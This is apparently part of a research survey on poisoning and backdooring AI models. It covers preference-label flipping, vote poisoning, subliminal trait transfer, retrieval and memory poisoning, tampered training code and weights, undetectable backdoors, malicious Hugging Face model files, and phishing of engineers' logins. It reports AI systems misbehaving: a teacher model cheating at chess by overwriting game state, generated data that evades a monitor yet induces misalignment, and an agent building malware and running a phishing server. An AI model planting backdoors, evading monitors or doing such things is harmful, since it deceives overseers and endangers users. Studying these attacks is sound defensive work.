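Even flipping 5% of the comparisons may not be enough on its own. In a newer experiment, Sanderson and colleagues did this but left the instruction data clean, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights showed no meaningful backdoor. Rando and Tramèr had also put their poisoned conversations into the instruction stage, which might explain the difference, although they report that the attack works without this. The two teams also used different models. Sanderson and colleagues did produce the backdoor when they poisoned the instruction data and the comparisons together, though neither had worked alone, so a lab that tested each dataset separately would have judged both harmless.

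Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). It keeps the same loss but calculates the score from the chat model's own probabilities:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant. DPO removes the obstacle that Rando and Tramèr ran into, because the harmful answer is already in the data and the chat model doesn't have to come up with it. In the small Qwen3 model, flipping 2% of the comparisons gave a success rate of 100% with clean instruction data. If Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, or about 22 examples, flipping 1% was enough for nearly the same result.

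An attacker could also choose which labels to flip. In the refusal example, a flip replaces a push of 0.12 in one direction with a push of 0.88 in the other, a total change of 1. The total is the same whatever the scores are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) builds on this property. In a simplified version of DPO, each flip shifts training by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far, so an attacker can calculate the shift beforehand. Reviewers would have trouble telling a few flips from honest mistakes, which *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes as an ordinary source of noise in preference data.

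### Votes from ordinary users

To poison feedback as an annotator, an attacker has to get hired or use someone else's login. Chatbot users can vote on answers without either, and some companies train on those votes. A user can choose the prompt and the vote but can't write the answer, which seems to leave little room for an attack.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this restriction in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. An even chance works well because a vote for an answer the model would always give has almost no effect, and an answer it never gives can't receive a vote. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, so the prompt works on a strong model, though the team didn't train GPT-5 on the votes.

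The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 items of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. They assembled the feedback themselves and did not vote on any live service. In multiple-choice tests, the trained model picked a false description of an invented animal, the "wag", 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Diluting the poisoned feedback did not help much, since 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones still gave a rate of 73%.

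Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is, because they show the model the false statement. When the team asked open questions such as "What is a wag?", the same amount of poison had no effect on either kind of falsehood. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained the planted content.

Insecure code was the exception. With the original 200 poisoned items, 60% of the programs the model wrote for open-ended tasks skipped a check on a website's security certificate. Hillel and colleagues suspect that votes strengthen a model's existing habit more easily than they teach it a new fact. That seems plausible, since the model's earlier training data presumably included plenty of code that skips the check and nothing about wags.

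The training method mattered too. For most of its tests, the team used a method that learns from single votes. When it switched to DPO with the same data on the wag, the figures were 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to the earlier ones, but both are far below 65%.

One person could cast 200 votes in a few days. The effect on a service that collects votes from hundreds of millions of people is much less certain, because the experiment diluted the poisoned data only a hundredfold and had none of the safeguards that a large company might use.

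### Data that other models write

Developers often have one model write training data for another. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that removing objectionable text from this data doesn't always stop the second model from picking up the first model's traits. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned an animal.

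The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the cat in 3.1% of its answers before training. That share rose to 91.1% after training on number lists from a copy biased towards cats. It was 2.9% after training on lists from an unbiased copy.

Researchers call the model that generates the data the "teacher" and the model trained on it the "student". If both began as copies of the same model, whatever makes the teacher prefer owls probably also slightly changes the numbers it generates. Training the student to reproduce those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it comes to prefer owls too.

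*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this more precisely in terms of steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that shift a model's behaviour when researchers add them to its internal activity. Students in these experiments learn to behave as if someone had added the teacher's vector. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, doubt that this is the whole explanation. They passed on the skill of counting letters, and their best student reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for the best single steering vector they found.

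The same team also transferred a backdoor, which would be more useful to an attacker than a preference for owls. The teacher, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights, answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. The researchers trained three students on about 90,000 of its number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 15.0% to 38.8% of prompts with a woman's name, with an average of 23.5%, and never on other prompts. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the game. Students trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

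Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which a developer gets by running the teacher. An attacker who publishes an ordinary text dataset supplies only the tokens the teacher picked. With text alone, the French backdoor took 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as with the probabilities. It peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

Transfer also seems to fail between models with different origins. A Nemotron model that learned from a letter-counting Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, about the same as a control's 9.3%. Transfer can fail even when the models share an origin. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a teacher with a biased prompt in only one of four models. Existing demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

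The most plausible victim is therefore a company that fine-tunes a popular open model on data generated by someone else's copy of the same model. Ai2's Olmo 3 wouldn't fit that description, because many of its fine-tuning answers came from DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, whose base models are different from its own.

### How clean data sharpens a backdoor

The German backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning* also came from number lists. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

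Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4.0% German.

A more likely explanation is confounding. The number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training favours the smallest adjustment that fits, and that adjustment links German to the task because the task is a far more prominent feature than a name. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, so no German appears there. The clean lists contain the same task without the German teacher's influence, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the name.

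The team expressed this in a formula for L, the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger appears in conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants to show the general shape of the effect, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% isn't independent evidence for the formula.

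Clean data can also limit a backdoor's effect to prompts that contain the trigger. In an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, 90 poisoned examples gave a model a new persona whether or not the trigger was present. Adding 3,000 benign examples made the persona appear only with the trigger. This would help an attacker, because a developer who tested the model without the trigger would not see the persona.

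The strengthening effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. In a test with no teacher, Qwen3 was trained on 600 requests from "Michael" for a bird's name, each answered with an obsolete 19th-century name. It then adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael on other subjects. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9%.

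It may also undermine a safety technique called inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on examples of cheating can add an instruction that openly asks for it, hoping the model will behave well without the instruction. When every training example was of this kind, the trained model later gave misaligned answers to prompts containing the instruction 6.7% of the time, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When 80% of the examples were clean and lacked the instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near the untrained model's level.

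These results come mostly from two small language models and purpose-built data, and the team did not test pretraining. The formula also can't account for a Gemma model that learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

Still, a developer could test a purchased dataset by training on it alone, see no effect, and then unknowingly create a backdoor by mixing in its own clean data. Screening the examples can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and the data still made a small research model misaligned.

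### Planted documents in a retrieval store

An attacker can change the answers of a chatbot that looks things up by planting a passage in the documents it searches, without tampering with its training. A typical retrieval system splits documents into passages and uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question, then adds the few passages with the closest lists to the prompt. To work, a planted passage has to be among the closest and then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

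Suppose a lamp shop gives customers 30 days to return goods. An attacker adds a note to the shop's document store that begins with "How long do I have to return a lamp?", followed by a claim that the limit is now 90 days. The opening closely matches what a customer would ask, so the search finds the note. The rest looks like an update to the real policy, so the model may well repeat it.

Zou and colleagues built attacks of this kind in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). One version requires no knowledge of the search program. Each planted text starts with the target question and continues with a passage that a language model wrote to support a wrong answer. Planting five such texts per question in databases of millions of texts produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. A large database offers little protection, because the planted texts only have to outrank the few genuine passages on the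 same question. If the attacker wrote all five passages that a search returns, nothing in the prompt contradicts the wrong answer.

The attacker has to predict each question and plant new texts for it. A planted document stops working once the operator deletes it from the retrieval store, whereas removing a backdoor from a model's weights takes further training.

How hard it is to plant a document in a retrieval store depends on where its documents come from. Only a few employees may be able to add to a collection of approved policies, but anyone can contribute to a store that automatically saves customers' emails or copies public web pages.

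Poisoned entries can also have no effect until a trigger appears. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which a very small number of poisoned entries created a backdoor without any training, and the backdoor had a high success rate.

Some AI agents save notes on past tasks to consult later. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) cites several attacks on these memories. In one, the attacker plants experiences that are correct in their original setting but don't apply elsewhere, and the agent draws too broad a lesson from them. In another, the attacker only sends requests. The agent carries them out, and its memory system turns the repeated behaviour into a lasting rule.

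False feedback can do similar damage to an agent whose weights never change. Some systems revise an agent's written instructions according to how well its attempts score, so a false score could plant a bad rule, much as a flipped label corrupts a reward model. An operator could read and correct the rule because it would be in plain language, but it may not look wrong if it gave good results on the task it came from.

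## Tampering with training code, algorithms and model files

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model by tampering with the training program or the finished weights, even if the lab has checked every document and label in its training data.

### One training step and what an attacker can change

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. The program runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers were. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

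new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on this batch

The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. If a weight is 2.00, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the step moves the weight to 1.95.

An attacker with write access to the right files can interfere with nearly every part of a model and its training. The code calculates the loss, picks the next batch and defines the architecture, which is the fixed arrangement of operations that turns an input and the weights into an answer. The weights are numbers stored in a file. Researchers have found ways to attack each of these parts without altering any example in the dataset.

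### Extra lessons in the loss code

Most training programs include open-source code from many contributors, and attackers have compromised software packages before. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) tested what an attacker could achieve by changing only the code that calculates the loss. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model.

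The altered code copies examples from the current batch, adds a trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label. It then returns a mixture of two losses:

loss = a × (loss on the real task) + b × (loss on the triggered copies)

The rest of the program works as usual and lowers both. The poisoned copies exist only briefly in the computer's memory, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal them.

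Choosing a and b is difficult because the right balance depends on data and a model that the attacker can't see. During training, the code therefore calculates a separate gradient for each task and picks the values of a and b, adding up to 1, that minimize the combined gradient. This keeps one task from overwhelming the other. In a test on a model that reads two-digit numbers, this method worked better than poisoning any fixed share of each batch.

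| Real task | Trigger | Accuracy on the real task, clean → backdoored | Success on the attacker's task, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the photographed scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
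| Count faces | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

In the face-counting test, the trigger made the model identify four particular people, using its normal outputs as a code for who was in the picture. The film-review backdoor works without any action by the attacker after training. Any reviewer who mentions the director Ed Wood triggers it, and the model then rates even a scathing review as positive.

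Reading the code would expose the attack. But when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular libraries in 2020, the libraries' automated tests checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its value. The attack also makes training slower and uses more memory. The attacker can limit this by altering only a tenth of the batches, or by waiting until the model has nearly finished learning. To notice the slowdown, a developer would then have to know quite precisely how long a normal run takes.

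Later work has moved from image classifiers to text generators. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that changes the training process of models that learn by restoring hidden words. For comparison, the researchers also built an attack that only poisons the training data.

### Clean examples in a harmful order

Training programs normally shuffle their examples, and few developers check that the shuffle is random. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed why the order matters by writing out the effect of N steps:

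final weights = starting weights − η × (sum of all N gradients) + η² × (a term that depends on the order) + smaller terms

The sum of the gradients measured at the starting weights is the same in any order. But each step changes the weights slightly, which changes later gradients, and the η² term captures this effect. An attacker can order the examples to make that term as harmful as possible.

The attack code doesn't need access to the model. It trains a small stand-in model on the same batches, uses it to estimate how hard each example is for the real model, and sorts the examples by difficulty. The code could be in the training program, the storage system or the software that handles file requests.

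On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained model reached 90.5% accuracy. Changing the order of whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the examples into new batches did far more damage. The best accuracy was then 31%, reached during the first pass through the data, before the attack had begun. In later passes the models did little better than random guessing. A text classifier for news stories lost less accuracy. Reordering its batches made almost no difference, while regrouping the examples cut accuracy from 90.9% to between 89.2% and 56.5%, depending on the sorting rule.

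Changing the order of the training data can even create a backdoor. The attacker calculates the gradient that images containing the trigger would produce, then searches the clean data for images that together give a similar gradient. Training on those clean images changes the weights almost as training on the trigger images would.

With a conspicuous trigger that affected 30% of the picture, the attack worked on 91% of test images when the attacker could see the model, and on up to 68% when the attacker could not. Putting triggered images into the training data worked on over 99%. A trigger made of nine white lines worked on only 34%, even when the attacker could see the model.

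This attack may not work on a large language model. The 91% result came from batches of 32 images, and the rate dropped to 77% with batches of 64 and 69% with batches of 128. Language models usually train on much larger batches. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that a bigger dataset offers more examples to choose from. The backdoor requires the program to repeat some examples and skip others, so a record of which examples it used could reveal the attack.

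*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested a weaker attack, which chose only the first 20 to 100 examples from a training set of 60,000, and found a smaller effect. Accuracy fell modestly, but the model kept learning. Specially made poisoned examples did more damage, typically leaving accuracy at 86% to 88%, compared with about 96% for a clean model.

An attacker who has already poisoned the data would gain little from also controlling its order. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on poisoned data, the attack worked best with the poison spread evenly, which is roughly what an ordinary shuffle does. When all the poison came first, training on the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero.

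### Backdoors in the architecture

Retraining a model from scratch on clean data would remove a backdoor that exists only in its weights, but not necessarily one in its architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that architectural backdoors can survive complete retraining.

The attack works by adding a path from the input to the output that training can't remove. For example, the refund classifier described earlier could contain an extra operation that adds a large number to the score for "pay" whenever the input contains the words "copper lantern". If the operation has no adjustable weights, training can't change it. An attacker could distribute such a design by publishing it as open-source code and waiting for others to build on it.

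*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a newer danger for companies that serve many users at once. These companies often save time by processing several users' requests in one batch. A tampered architecture could mix data within the batch, letting one user read or alter another's answers. The survey also warns that automated tools for designing networks produce complicated structures in which an extra path is hard to spot. Tampering should be easier to detect in a familiar design, since a lab can compare the code with a trusted copy.

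### Editing the weights of a finished model

An attacker who can edit the file of weights can add a backdoor without data or a training run. Suppose one unit inside the refund classifier responds to "copper lantern", and its connection to the "pay" score has a weight of 0 because the phrase never mattered. Changing that 0 to 10 could create a backdoor. Real networks rarely have such a convenient unit, so an attacker would normally have to adjust many weights or add new ones.

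Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no practical amount of testing will reveal it. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell certain applicants a small change to their paperwork that guarantees approval.

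Their method uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats a few unimportant details of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a signature on the rest, and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography already depends on this assumption. If they do exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Even someone who had collected many doctored applications couldn't use them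 to make a new one.

This protection holds against testers with black-box access, who can only query the model. Testers with white-box access can also read the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the signature checker is then easy to find.

### Backdoors hidden from people who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result, but for a much narrower class of models. Its main example is a method called random Fourier features, which gives a yes-or-no answer from the sign of a sum:

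answer = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))]

Here x is the input, and g₁·x means multiplying the matching entries of the lists g₁ and x and adding the results. The program draws the lists g and the shifts b at random and never changes them, so training sets only the weights w.

The attacker picks a secret list k and draws each g so that g·k falls very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer changes whatever weights training produced.

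A tester who doesn't know k would have to distinguish the attacker's lists from ordinary random ones to detect this. Cryptographers call this problem Continuous Learning With Errors. It is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on that lattice problem being hard, so an efficient test that reliably found the backdoor would also undermine that encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a similar backdoor for a simple network of another type, using a different hard problem.

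The attacker in this scheme runs the correct training program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could demand mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed program and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client could supply the random numbers or insist on proof that they were random. Shumailov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the numbers that determine the order of the training examples.

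The white-box proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose random part stays fixed, whereas modern networks have many layers and training adjusts all of them. The backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

Further training isn't guaranteed to undo tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives identical answers and never changes under gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary fine-tuning. But an owner who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it hadn't changed, and should be suspicious.

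They also suggested averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This blocks the backdoor if the alterations are much larger than the attacker's change, but larger alterations also make the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other researchers followed up in 2025 with *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a paper on removing backdoors without detecting them.

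Several papers have tried to close the gap between the theory and real models. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turned the cosine construction into a working program. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) addressed already-trained classifiers with many layers, because the original proof relies on knowing how the weights were drawn. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studied a stronger kind of secrecy in deep networks with public weights, one that doesn't depend on limits to the tester's computing power.

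For language models, the theory is still far from practice. One construction can hide a backdoor in a language model even from people who can inspect its weights, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that still takes too much computation to use. Another builds cryptographic checks into the weights so that testers can't trigger the backdoor, but they may still be able to detect it.

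These proofs also concern an attacker who controls the training or the finished model, not an outsider who poisons web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable statistical traces, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests a similar view. The proofs therefore don't show that looking for poisoned data is hopeless.

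### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI company is against Tian Keyu, an intern dismissed in August 2024 by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. According to a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance explained the dismissal in an internal notice that November. The company accused him of writing and altering code to attack his own team's training runs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

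ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and cited in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still under way on 13 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The company has also said that the rumoured scale of the sabotage, with more than 8,000 processors affected at a cost of over ten million dollars, is seriously exaggerated.

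Tian admits interfering but disputes the scale. In an October 2026 podcast, he said he used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs because that intern had been stopping colleagues' programs. He said he did this about five times in ten days and rejected the word "poisoning".

On the day the podcast appeared, five former colleagues published a much more serious account under their own names, which 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises. They say the sabotage lasted from March 2024 until the end of July. According to them, Tian first added noise to the weights of a text-processing model that an image project depended on, and later targeted a video project called Goku.

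The colleagues say they found the tools in his personal folder. One reversed the direction of the training step, so the weight in the earlier example would have moved from 2.00 to 2.05 instead of 1.95. Another secretly doubled the size of each step while the logs showed normal values, which would have moved the weight to 1.90. A third change made the shuffle depend on the current time, so the team couldn't repeat a failed run to find the cause.

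虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) stresses that this is one side's account, and by 15 October Tian had not publicly answered the technical claims. If the colleagues are right, one intern interfered with the learning rate, the data order and the weights for more than four months before anyone caught him. The damage they describe is failed training, which, unlike a backdoor, at least makes people look for a cause.

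### When the model file itself is dangerous

A backdoored model does harm through its answers. Its file may contain only numbers, so antivirus software has nothing to detect. But a model file can also carry ordinary malware, which attacks the computer that opens it. The malware works even if the model is sound or the file contains no model.

Some model files can carry malicious code because loading them runs instructions stored inside. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an attacker can add others. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes malicious models that used pickle to open a connection through which the attacker could control the victim's computer. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely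 used machine-learning library, also block unexpected instructions in pickle files by default.

A safe format for the weights doesn't protect a user who agrees to run other files. Some models come with their own Python code, which runs if the user turns on a loading option called trust_remote_code. Others come with instructions to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) reported that a copy of an OpenAI model included a script that installed a password stealer on Windows computers. Hugging Face had counted more than 200,000 downloads by the time it removed the copy.

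On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that all five used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers.

The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a small program, stored with the model, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A template can add instructions that the user never sees. In three of the repositories, the words "What is" in a user's message made the template insert a fake instruction to download and run a script. An AI agent with permission to run commands might follow that instruction.

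The other two repositories, from an account called Mir2k, used a slower method. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part that the model-loading software doesn't read. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer. On 26 November the account changed both templates so that the model would start every reply with a command for the user to run, which would extract and start the hidden program. The Safetensors format would have prevented hiding a program there, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but models in that format can still have malicious templates.

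To the user, a template that reacts to "What is" looks much like a backdoor. But it leaves the weights untouched, so replacing the template removes the behavior. The technique was not entirely new. Düzgün cites a July 2025 demonstration by the company Pillar Security and a 2026 study that tested poisoned templates on 18 models.

The word "victims" in Malspark's headline is an overstatement. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a download led to infection only if a user or an agent then ran the command. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and that copies from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that activates it.

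Five in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, but that isn't the overall rate of malicious models on the site, because a scan on one day misses everything that Hugging Face has already taken down. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an exact copy of one malicious file still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, with 173 downloads.

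ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a different campaign, which the security company JFrog had reported on 24 November. A new account published a credential-stealing program disguised as a small Llama model. The program could run through the model's own Python code, pickle files or the chat template. It collected passwords and tokens from the computer it ran on and saved them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Five hours later the account published a second fake model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning.

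Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. But if a malicious file like this stole a token with write access to a lab's datasets, an attacker could use the token to poison the lab's training data.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built the malware for an unidentified person. Fourteen seconds after uploading the first model, the agent tested it on its own machine, and the program published the agent's API key and database password. The leaked data also showed that the agent was running a phishing server.

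## How phishing captures a login, and which sign-in methods resist it

Phishing attacks on an engineer's login differ mainly in which part of the sign-in they exploit.

Employees typically sign in at work with a password and then a second proof, such as a six-digit code from a phone app. This is called multi-factor authentication. If both are correct, the site gives the browser a session cookie. Until the session expires, anyone with a copy of the cookie can usually act as the employee. An attacker can try to get the password, the code or the cookie, or can let the victim sign in properly and then trick them into approving something.

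### Fake login pages and relays

In the simplest attack, the victim types a password into a copy of a familiar login page, which sends the password to the attacker. In September 2026, the security company Cofense found emails imitating OpenAI's billing notices that collected ChatGPT logins and payment details, as Ahmed reports in *Fake OpenAI Billing Emails Target ChatGPT Users in Credential Harvesting Phishing Scam* (2026).

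A password alone won't open an account that needs a second proof of identity, so some attackers try to sign in while the victim is still on the fake page. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) describes websites that posed as advertising tools for AI products. One imitated a tool for Muse, Meta's AI agent, and appeared little more than a week after Meta launched Muse. When a visitor clicked to connect an account, the page drew a fake login window with Google's genuine address in a fake address bar. As the visitor typed, an operator tried the password on the real site, saw which second proof it required and made the matching prompt appear. The operator ended up signed in to the account.

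Researchers at the security company Trellix warn that even experienced users may not be able to tell such a window from a real one by looking (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A fake window can't be dragged beyond the edge of the browser, so trying to do this is one way to check.

A relay automates the operator's job. The attacker's server fetches the real login page, shows it to the victim, and passes everything the victim types to the real site. The site accepts the password and code and sends back a session cookie, which the attacker's server keeps. The code no longer works, but the attacker can use the cookie to access the account without it. Security companies call this an adversary-in-the-middle attack.

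Attackers can rent relays. Island, which makes a browser for businesses, studied a rented relay called NovaCookies that captures Microsoft 365 sessions. Campaigns that look unrelated can come from the same rented product, so blocking one web address removes only a disposable part of the operation. The bait doesn't have to involve AI. In an April 2026 campaign that Microsoft (2026) analysed, emails about a supposed disciplinary case led recipients to a relay that took session tokens.

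### Real login pages that serve the attacker

Televisions lack a convenient keyboard, so many services let owners sign in with a device code. The television shows a short code, which the owner enters on the service's website using a phone. Once the owner approves the request, the service gives the television a token. In device-code phishing, the attacker's program requests the code and the attacker persuades someone else to enter it. The victim sees the service's genuine login page and address, but the attacker's program gets the token and the access it allows. Securonix, a security company, attributes the weakness to the loose link between the device that starts the request and the one that approves it.

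A campaign in November 2026 used both this method and a relay. According to TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites*, the attackers built websites for fake events, including an OpenAI livestream and an Anthropic presentation at an Amazon conference. Visitors had to sign in to claim gifts such as a free ChatGPT subscription. Those who chose Microsoft got a device code from Kali365, a rented service, then saw a fake Microsoft page that collected more credentials and cookies. Those who chose Google went through a relay. Push Security, the company that found the campaign, didn't know how people reached the sites.

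The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) had already warned about Kali365 in May. It advised organisations to restrict device-code sign-in but exempt emergency accounts, so that administrators don't lock themselves out.

An attacker can also get a token by asking the victim to authorise an app. Many cloud accounts let outside apps read mail, files or code with the owner's permission. The victim sees a genuine approval page with a list of permissions, and if they agree, the provider gives the attacker's app its own token. The attacker never learns the password, and changing it may not cancel the token, in which case someone has to remove the app in the account's settings.

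In the summer of 2026, several Push Security employees received invitations to an OpenAI workspace that an attacker had created and named after the company. OpenAI's own system sent the invitations. Nobody joined, so the attacker's purpose is uncertain, but staff who mistook the workspace for their employer's might have put confidential material in it.

### Phone calls, job offers and commands

Since May 2026, attackers posing as the IT help desk have been calling employees on their personal phones. Microsoft (2026) reports that the caller claims a login setting needs an urgent update, often a passkey (a newer replacement for the password). The link that follows leads to a relay or a device-code request. If the employee opens it on a personal phone, the company's security software may record nothing, and investigators may have only the employee's memory of the call to explain how the break-in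 started.

These attackers move fast. In one case, the intruder was looking through the victim's list of applications two minutes after the first sign-in attempt and requesting access to shared documents after eleven minutes. The group also registers its own phone number or authenticator app on the account so it can pass later sign-in checks without the victim.

A related campaign, active since April, used the passkey story even more directly. In *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, Bordjiba (2026) of Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, analysed the attackers' software. A caller guides the victim through web pages that seem to create a passkey but don't. Meanwhile, the attacker probably registers their own passkey on the victim's Microsoft account. Microsoft then emails the victim a genuine notice that a passkey was added, which the victim takes as confirmation.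 Okta inferred this from the software and had not directly observed a stolen Microsoft account.

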